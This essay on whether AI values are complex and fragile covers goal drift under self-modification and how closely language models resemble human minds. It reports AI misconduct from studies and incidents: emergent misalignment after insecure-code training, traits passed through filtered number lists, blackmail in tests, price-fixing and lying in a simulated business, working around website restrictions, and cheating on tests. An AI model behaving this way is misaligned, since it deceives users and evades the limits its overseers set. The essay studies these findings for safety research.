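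The case that human values are complex is fairly good. *Complexity of Value*, a LessWrong article, starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty and friendship. The items don't seem to reduce to one another, and many would be hard to define in code. A critic of Yudkowsky's pointed out that ethics might still have a simple core, just as the Mandelbrot set, an intricate mathematical shape, comes from repeating one short formula. But nobody has found such a formula for ethics, so designers can't use one.

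Fragility is a separate claim, and it depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose there are ten parts, each with a score between 0 and 1:

- If total value is their **average**, losing one part completely costs at most a tenth of the total.
- If total value is their **product**, losing one part completely leaves nothing.

Boredom is the standard example of how a difference in one value could spoil the outcome even when the other values are kept. Aliens who shared nearly all our values but hardly ever got bored might find the single best experience available to them and replay it forever with trivial variations. Most people would regard that as a terrible waste of a universe.

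A LessWrong reader objected that any efficient agent will act bored when repetition stops it from learning something useful, and that exploring a galaxy would keep it busy for a very long time. Another reader replied that this was like saying an efficient agent feels hunger whenever it needs to eat. The first reader was right that intelligence brings some curiosity, but an agent would be curious only about how to reach its goals. A machine built to mine gold would keep trying new ways of mining without ever losing interest in gold.

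A reader of Sotala's draft thought that Goertzel and the Institute really disagreed about whether values are complex and fragile, since Goertzel had offered "Growth, Choice, and Joy" as a sufficient set of values while admitting that those words are very ambiguous. The average is the better model for the historical changes that made Goertzel think human value is robust, because many people held the values and could make up for one another's gaps. A hospital manager with no interest in music does little damage to music, because other people look after it. The product becomes a more plausible model as one agent controls more. If that agent controlled everything, nobody else could protect what it didn't value. Whether value is fragile therefore depends largely on premise 0.

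People can still hit a small target if they aim for it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of aircraft, which are common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies. But aircraft designers had many test flights and could survive their crashes.

### Drift through self-modification and GOLEM

A machine could also start with good values and lose them by rewriting itself. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) says the organisation's main worry was that nobody knew how to create a self-modifying AI "with known, stable preferences". MIRI was less concerned about bad people building AI.

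Goertzel took this problem seriously well before the dispute over the Scary Idea. In an early essay, he proposed that some ways of organising values are more likely than others to survive as an AI repeatedly modifies itself to become more intelligent. In a later blog post (Goertzel, 2008), he called the problem "goal drift" and offered a mathematical way of thinking about it, but warned that the equations proved nothing.

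Muehlhauser expected an advanced AGI to want to keep its goals, but those goals may still drift if it checks each new version of itself only against the one before. Suppose it rejects any rewrite that moves its goals by more than one unit. After 1,000 rewrites, small random shifts could have carried it about 32 units from where it started. If the shifts all went in the same direction, it could be 1,000 units away without having failed a check. Comparing every version with the *original* goals would keep it within one unit.

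GOLEM, the Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture, relies on a comparison with the original goals. Goertzel (2014), in *GOLEM*, describes a structure that engineers could wrap around many different AGI designs. In outline, it works like this:

1. The AGI inside the wrapper acts in the world.
2. The system searches for improved versions of that AGI.
3. A powerful but specialised AI component estimates how likely each version is to achieve the goals that the system began with.
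4. The system adopts a new version only if it does better by that standard.

The AGI can therefore change almost beyond recognition while the standard for judging its changes stays the same. Goertzel argued informally that such a system *may* be able to keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. He hoped it would be "probably beneficial" and "almost surely not destructive". In the 2010 essay that IEET reprinted, he said that, as far as he knew, GOLEM was closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public.

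He also said there that it was horribly inefficient and that nobody could build it in the near future. The third step would take a lot of computation because, to judge a candidate, the system has to predict what a mind cleverer than its current one would do in a complicated world. If it compared 10,000 candidates and simulated 1,000 possible futures for each, it would need ten million simulations for a single upgrade. An ordinary AGI project could make the upgrade, see what happened and move on, so it would probably get to advanced AGI first.

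GOLEM also would not correct the errors that Sotala described. If its initial goals contained the mistaken idea that "at all times" means "at every reading", it would keep that idea through every upgrade. Its designers would have to get the concepts right before they switched it on, which Goertzel thought people couldn't do by writing definitions.

Goertzel later looked for a middle ground between fixed goals and goals that drift freely. In a blog post, Goertzel (2020) wrote that giving an AGI the goal of improving itself is not very controversial, but that letting it improve its goals is "a bit dodgier". People revise their goals as they mature, but an AGI's revised goals might suit humans less and less. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) proposes goals about goals. Some would keep a system's goals stable, and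 others would let them change at a moderate pace while preserving certain critical features. Allowing moderate change fits his belief that human values should keep developing, but someone still has to decide which features are critical.

### A human mind with superhuman power

A reader of Sotala's draft argued that even if the builders overcame all these problems and produced an AGI with the values of an ordinary, decent person, this might not be enough. The AGI might become a *singleton*, a system with enough control over the world to stop anyone from developing a rival. Nobody would trust a living human with that job, the reader argued, so the AGI would need "really amazing ethics" rather than human-level ethics. If it neither became a singleton nor created one, the question would come up again with the next AGI. The reader admitted that this could go on for a long time if singletons are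 unlikely.

The fragility argument also suggests that a human-like machine could be dangerous. If a powerful agent with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then so might a powerful person whose values differ slightly from yours. But anyone who would be fairly content to see a kind stranger in charge has a reason to doubt that values are that fragile.

In 2015, Sotala raised the worry that an AI might behave well only as long as it needed people's approval. Many people may behave decently because society rewards them for it and punishes them if they don't. He cited the saying that power corrupts, and the writer David Brin's argument that powerful people behave well only when others can hold them to account. Teaching an AI to hold every value for its own sake wouldn't completely solve this, because some values *should* depend on circumstances. Property rights, for example, had to change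 when aeroplanes began to fly over people's land.

Wang's readers answer that we don't generally fear very clever people, which is reasonable evidence that intelligence alone doesn't make people cruel. But clever people still depend on others, so rulers whom nobody could remove are a closer comparison, and their record is much worse.

Builders could reply that such rulers had appetites for status and revenge that came from evolution, and that an AGI needn't have them. They could also try to keep the AGI answerable to people, as Goertzel hoped to do through shared governance. Sotala's premise 0 is that this control will eventually end. He would need to defend that separately, because it doesn't follow from anything about how machines learn concepts.

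## How close language models are to human minds

Companies went on to build a different kind of machine from the ones Goertzel and Sotala described. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, have no purpose-built stores for facts, skills and goals, and developers don't teach them in a virtual preschool. But they aren't random minds either. Developers make them in two stages. In *pretraining*, a neural network learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. This produces a *base model*, which will continue any document, including a recipe or a racist speech. In *post-training*, developers adjust the network further so that it answers questions as a particular character would, usually a helpful and honest assistant.

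In both stages, builders put a great deal of information about people into the machine, as the AGI researchers said they would. The researchers had expected a machine to get this information by living among people, but a language model gets most of it by reading.

Whether the result is close to a human mind depends on what "close" means. It has at least four senses, which bear on different parts of the 2010 dispute:

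| Sense | Question | Claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Does the model process information as a brain does? | A workable mind must have a human-like architecture |
| Internal concepts | Does it divide the world into the categories that people use? | A machine will learn our concepts wrongly |
| Ordinary behaviour | Does it respond as people do in familiar situations? | Hardly any, since both sides thought a dangerous AI might seem normal at first |
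| Motives in unfamiliar situations | What does it try to bring about when its training doesn't quite fit? | A designed and taught machine will care about people |

A system can resemble a human mind in one way and differ from it in another. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as an accountant by a different mechanism, and identical twins with very similar brains can want very different things. The AGI researchers' objection that real AI designs are not random points in the space of possible minds depends mostly on whether those designs have humanlike motives, which are harder to test for than humanlike answers or mechanisms.

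### Mechanism

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, compared language models with recordings from electrodes implanted in the brains of ten epilepsy patients, who listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers ran the transcript through models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters, then used each model's internal activity to predict the electrical activity at 160 electrodes in the brain's language areas. They fitted the predictions on nine-tenths of the podcast and tested them on the rest.

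Larger models predicted brain activity better, but the improvement levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested a small network with random weights, the nearest thing in the study to a random mind. It predicted brain activity significantly worse than the same network did after training, so much of the likeness comes from learning.

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel (2025) compared the order of processing in language models with the order of brain responses in people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. A language model processes each word in a series of layers. The early layers best matched the brain's early responses to a word, and the deeper layers best matched its later ones. This was true of both transformers, the design behind today's chatbots, and recurrent networks, an older design that reads one word at a time.

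These results support Goertzel's mind-world principle, which says that systems dealing with the same material should develop matching structure. Something like that seems to have happened in two quite different architectures, although no designer set out to copy how the brain handles speech. That weakens another of his ideas, that engineers must supply a human-like architecture.

The likeness is also partial. A model's internal activity consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers per word, and the researchers could use any combination of them to predict an electrode's signal. Their success shows that models and brains represent some of the same features of speech, but they might process those features differently. Goertzel described some large differences in a 2026 debate that the podcaster Liron Shapira published as *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He said that a model learns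 from the internet rather than from life and that its developers then freeze its weights, whereas a brain keeps learning while it acts.

We can't infer from any of this what a model will try to do, since kind people and cruel people presumably understand a podcast in much the same way.

### Internal concepts

Researchers often compare concepts by showing someone three objects and asking which is the odd one out. Given a lion, a tiger and a toaster, nearly everybody picks the toaster, and millions of less obvious choices reveal which features people attend to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes a study in which Du and colleagues analysed 4.7 million of these judgments about 1,854 objects, some made by people and the rest by ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. They reduced each set of judgments to 66 dimensions. Most of the models' dimensions made sense to human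 readers (one was "animal-related"), and they closely matched the human ones.

The match between language models' concepts and people's is imperfect. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested how well the concepts inside LLaMA3-70B predicted people's choices. The model scored below the ceiling of about 68% set by how often people agree with each other, on a task where guessing would score 33%. It differed from people on dimensions that depend on sight, which is unsurprising because the people were looking at pictures and the model had learned from text.

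Sotala argued in 2012 that a machine without human inductive biases would most likely learn our concepts wrongly. He had largely abandoned this view by 2015, and these studies suggest that he was right to. But they cover concrete things like lions and toasters, and a close match on those doesn't rule out small errors in concepts like harm and consent, which would be enough for his argument.

Models also form concepts of character. A *persona vector* is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. Researchers can make the model show more or less of the trait by pushing its activity along that direction. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found usable vectors for the traits it studied within the first 0.22% of OLMo-3's pretraining. These vectors still worked after post-training, even though that training changed how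 strongly the model expressed the traits. A model therefore has some notion of what malicious people are like long before anyone trains it to be helpful.

It may have other concepts that we lack. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, call these "xeno-representations" and give a mathematical reason to think there is room for them. In outline:

1. Every human description is a finite string of symbols, so in principle one could put all possible descriptions in a list.
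2. The internal states of an idealised model vary continuously, and there are too many ways of sorting such states into groups for any list to contain them all.
3. Some of the distinctions that a model could make therefore have no description.

The argument is sound but proves very little about actual models, because it applies equally to the states of a human brain or a glass of water. Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a trained model uses any of these distinctions. Their point about method is more useful. Researchers usually begin with a human concept, such as deception, and look for it inside the model. They would find plenty of human concepts this way even if the model were full of nonhuman ones.

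Strange concepts wouldn't necessarily make a model dangerous. Bats presumably have some that we can't share.

### Ordinary behaviour

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether models respond as people do. The researchers assembled transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and nearly 26 million responses, and measured how well models predicted what each person did next. In one task, participants decided whether "bunkpunk" is an English word.

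Base models did better than the assistants that developers had made from them in almost every direct comparison. The differences were small. Binz and colleagues measured them in standard deviations, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small, and found an average loss of 0.11 after training to follow instructions and 0.14 after training to reason step by step. But the gap grew from one generation to the next. In the Qwen family of models it was:

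| Generation | Average loss from instruction training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3 | 0.13 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.16 |

The base models became more human-like over the same period. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up people's biases and rules of thumb from text, and that post-training then replaces them with correct answers. Further training can also make a model more human-like. Binz and colleagues evaluated Centaur, a model trained further on some of the same human experiments, and it predicted people better than it had before that training, even on tasks it hadn't seen.

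We can infer little about safety from these findings. A model that stops making a common mistake in logic becomes less like us but no worse, and Goertzel always wanted an AGI that was more rational than people. The study does show that learning from human text is only the first part of a model's training. The more developers train a model afterwards, the less we can infer from that first stage.

Models are drifting from people in their use of language, too. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that many leading models use constructions that English grammar allows but people seldom produce and have trouble following. It suggests that training for coding and mathematics doesn't give models the reward that people get in conversation for being easy to understand. This matters for safety because reading what a model writes is one of the main ways to supervise it.

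### Motives in unfamiliar situations

A revealing experiment on motives comes from Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model scored how harmful the answers were.

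The retrained model sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, and ran several comparisons to find out what caused it:

| Extra training | Answers to unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% misaligned |
| Insecure code, with no warning | 20% misaligned |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
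| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class | No similar effect |
| Complying with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model became more willing to comply |

The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. The effect also appeared in a base model, so post-training alone can't be the cause.

In the fourth row, the code was the same and only the apparent intention behind it had changed. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, offer an explanation in *The Persona Selection Model*. They suggest that a network learns to write a great many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then works as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Somebody who secretly puts flaws in other people's code is probably malicious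 in other ways too, while somebody who does it for a class is just being helpful. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play.

Some direct evidence supports this account. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that strengthened with emergent misalignment. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

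The AGI researchers' objection gets some support from the fact that the bad traits that appeared together also go together in people, or at least in our stories about people. A random mind would have no reason to connect insecure code with Nazism. But human character doesn't usually change so easily. It would be very surprising if a fifth of a programmer's opinions became monstrous because her employer made her write 6,000 pieces of insecure code.

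The experiment is a limited test of motives because it measured mostly what the model said, and Betley and colleagues warn that their measures may not predict practical harm. The Institute's scenarios depend on a machine that pursues a particular goal, but Betley and colleagues describe the model's nasty behaviour as diffuse rather than directed at one.

A related experiment is harder to explain in human terms. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. Children don't learn cruelty from lists of harmless numbers, and it's difficult to see what a reader could learn about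 anyone's character from one, so the persona account doesn't obviously cover this case. The result is also a problem for anyone who relies on teaching, because a careful teacher could inspect every lesson and find nothing wrong.

#### Where the character comes from

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that the Assistant may be a patchwork of fragments from many speakers. It inherits whatever values those fragments contain, so its developers don't choose its values from scratch.

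Some of the human writing that shapes language models is fiction. Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, a phrase about being careful not to reveal a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as making paperclips. They think it extremely unlikely that anything in Claude's post-training rewarded this. Paperclips are the standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model was probably supplying the secret that an AI in such a story would have, which would mean that people who wrote about paperclip maximizers out of fear have slightly influenced the character of real AIs.

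One possible remedy is to add descriptions of well-behaved AIs to the pretraining text. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, who found that doing this produced a better assistant, while adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs produced a worse one. Of these findings, this is perhaps the closest to what Goertzel and Wang predicted, because it shows that early examples affect later conduct.

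Asking a model is also not a good way for its teacher to find out whether the lessons worked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' accounts of how they would behave with what they did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (a score of 0.35) than its own answers did (0.24). Models seem to have a reasonable theory of how AI assistants behave in general but almost no knowledge of how they differ from one another. The largest models were no better at this. Yet models do differ, and in tests of how they act as agents, about 97% of the variation that the researchers could reliably measure was specific to the model.

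#### Whether there is anything behind the character

On one view, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. If the Assistant is the only part of the system with goals, making the system safe means giving the Assistant a good character. On the opposite view, which Marks and colleagues call the "shoggoth" view after a monster from horror fiction, the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.

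One experiment shows how hard it is to tell. A user's message tells Claude Sonnet 4.5 that a coin flip will decide its task, with heads giving it an easy probability problem, which it prefers, and tails asking it to work out how to poison a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the model has to continue it in the *user's* voice. Claude wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about an even chance.

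The Assistant's preferences affected words that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. This might be a sign of an agent behind the character, or the character might have influenced the text around its own words. Marks and colleagues don't think the evidence settles the matter. They expect training to reuse characters the network already has, because this is easier than developing a new source of goals. But they also think that much more post-training would give other goals more opportunity to develop. They hadn't noticed their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

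Even without a shoggoth, the character can behave badly. When researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to maximise the profits of a simulated business, it fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

### Alien drives or human ones

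In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them, and so can't choose what the systems will want. They compare training to natural selection. Nobody watching our ancestors evolve would have predicted that we would love ice cream, and they think a mature AI's preferences will be just as hard to foresee and almost certainly won't match ours. Their evidence that today's models have "alien drives" includes cases in which Claude blackmailed people in tests, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT flattered its users absurdly.

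Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, reply that none of this behavior is alien, since blackmail and flattery are human vices and Hitler was human. They argue that the evidence better fits a theory of "human drives". They also reject the comparison between training and evolution, because natural selection can adjust only an animal's genes, which contain none of what the animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training adjusts every connection in the network. They think training is more like raising a person, and conclude that "You do get what you train for." In their example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

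One reader of the essay replied that developers have much less control than this implies. They could in principle adjust each connection deliberately, but in practice they choose a fairly crude measure of success, apply a rule simple enough to fit easily into DNA, and see what happens.

Emergent misalignment supports each side on a different point. Betley's team trained a model to write insecure code, and it also praised Nazis. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training can have effects that surprise the people doing it. But the model behaved like a recognisable type of person, as Barnett and colleagues would expect.

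The researchers' theory shares a weakness they find in the book, though. People have written about every kind of cruelty and folly, so almost anything a language model does wrong will resemble something human. The result with the filtered numbers is one of the few that look alien, and it concerns how a model learns a trait rather than the trait itself.

The two sides also disagree about what a model's good behaviour shows. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model's friendliness is weak evidence, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a colleague's homemade cookies of being poisoned. The comparison isn't quite fair, because nobody has trained the colleague to look generous. *Strangers to Themselves* also gives us a reason to discount what models say about their own values. But Barnett and colleagues rely mainly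 on what models do in millions of conversations, many of them unlike anything in training. This is better evidence than a model's description of itself, though it wouldn't reveal a model that behaved well only until it had more power.

Barnett and colleagues argue for improving AI by trial and error, which is essentially what Goertzel proposed in 2010, but they can now cite evidence that it has worked. They say models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, noticed problems and fixed them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this works while an AI is too weak to resist, but think it stops working once an AI could kill us. Barnett and colleagues answer that there will be a long period between those two stages, when AIs are about as hard to control as a large company such as Microsoft and people can still correct them.

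#### An AI need not be alien to be dangerous

Another reader called alien preferences a red herring. If a single human being became superintelligent, the reader argued, the risk of disaster would be high because that person would have preferences, probably selfish ones, that the rest of us don't share. A second reader pointed out that the book makes a different argument, which depends on the preferences being alien.

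This argument may be different, but it is better, because nothing that Barnett and colleagues say about human drives refutes it. They reply in advance that anyone who would accept superintelligent humans should accept AIs that are morally similar to humans. That works against Yudkowsky and Soares, who favour enhancing human intelligence, but somebody who is frightened of superintelligent humans can agree and reject both. They also say that most chatbots, like most people, aren't vicious. This is reassuring if there are many AIs of roughly equal strength, but much less so if one gets far ahead of the others. A third reader thought it very unlikely that any one being would dominate all the rest, and guessed that the chance was less than 0.001% over the next ten years.

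### What Goertzel makes of language models

In his October 2025 reply to the book, Goertzel wrote that scaled-up language models won't become AGI because they lack the necessary cognitive architecture. But he also took them as a hint that machines can learn values.

He can hold both views, but the first weakens the second. If an AGI will work very differently from a language model, we can infer less about teaching an AGI from success in teaching language models. And it isn't entirely encouraging that developers can influence a model easily, since Betley's team made one worse with 6,000 examples.

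The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read a draft of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was less certain than either side. In a blog post with the same title, he doubted whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in any sense that matters in practice, which is close to Goertzel's position. But he also thought that any open-minded person should move some way towards Yudkowsky's view, because models had already lied to people in pursuit of goals and cheated on their tests, as Yudkowsky had warned.

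In the 2026 debate, Shapira separated three claims that people had often run together:

1. Somewhere among all possible AIs, there is an extremely intelligent one with terrible values.
2. AIs like that make up a large share of the possible ones.
3. People will build one.

Goertzel thought the first claim was probably true and was less sure of the second. He said only the third matters, and Shapira agreed. Goertzel compared arguing about random minds to arguing that a random child wouldn't love him, when he had raised his own children in a specific way.

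Shapira asked how much of the children's compassion was built in. Goertzel replied that the capacity for compassion was built in and that a loving upbringing brought it out. He said an AGI would likewise need a suitable architecture, with compassion among its top goals, and people who worked with it on beneficial projects as it matured. He didn't think this was harder than other major feats of engineering.

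He admitted, however, that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI that started out nasty would become kind. He had a mathematical argument that a compassionate AI would probably stay compassionate, but only once it was well above human level. His team's OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with symbolic memory and can rewrite its own code, was also failing in small ways, sometimes misunderstanding what its users wanted or disabling itself. The team hadn't yet added the goal system meant to make it benevolent.

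He admitted that the mainstream AI industry isn't following this recipe. This was his most important admission, because the builders' objection depends on what people actually build. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down everyone's progress, he still chose to speed it up, because he expected his own group to reach AGI before the others. He also said he didn't aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic, and hoped volunteers writing open-source code would make up the difference.
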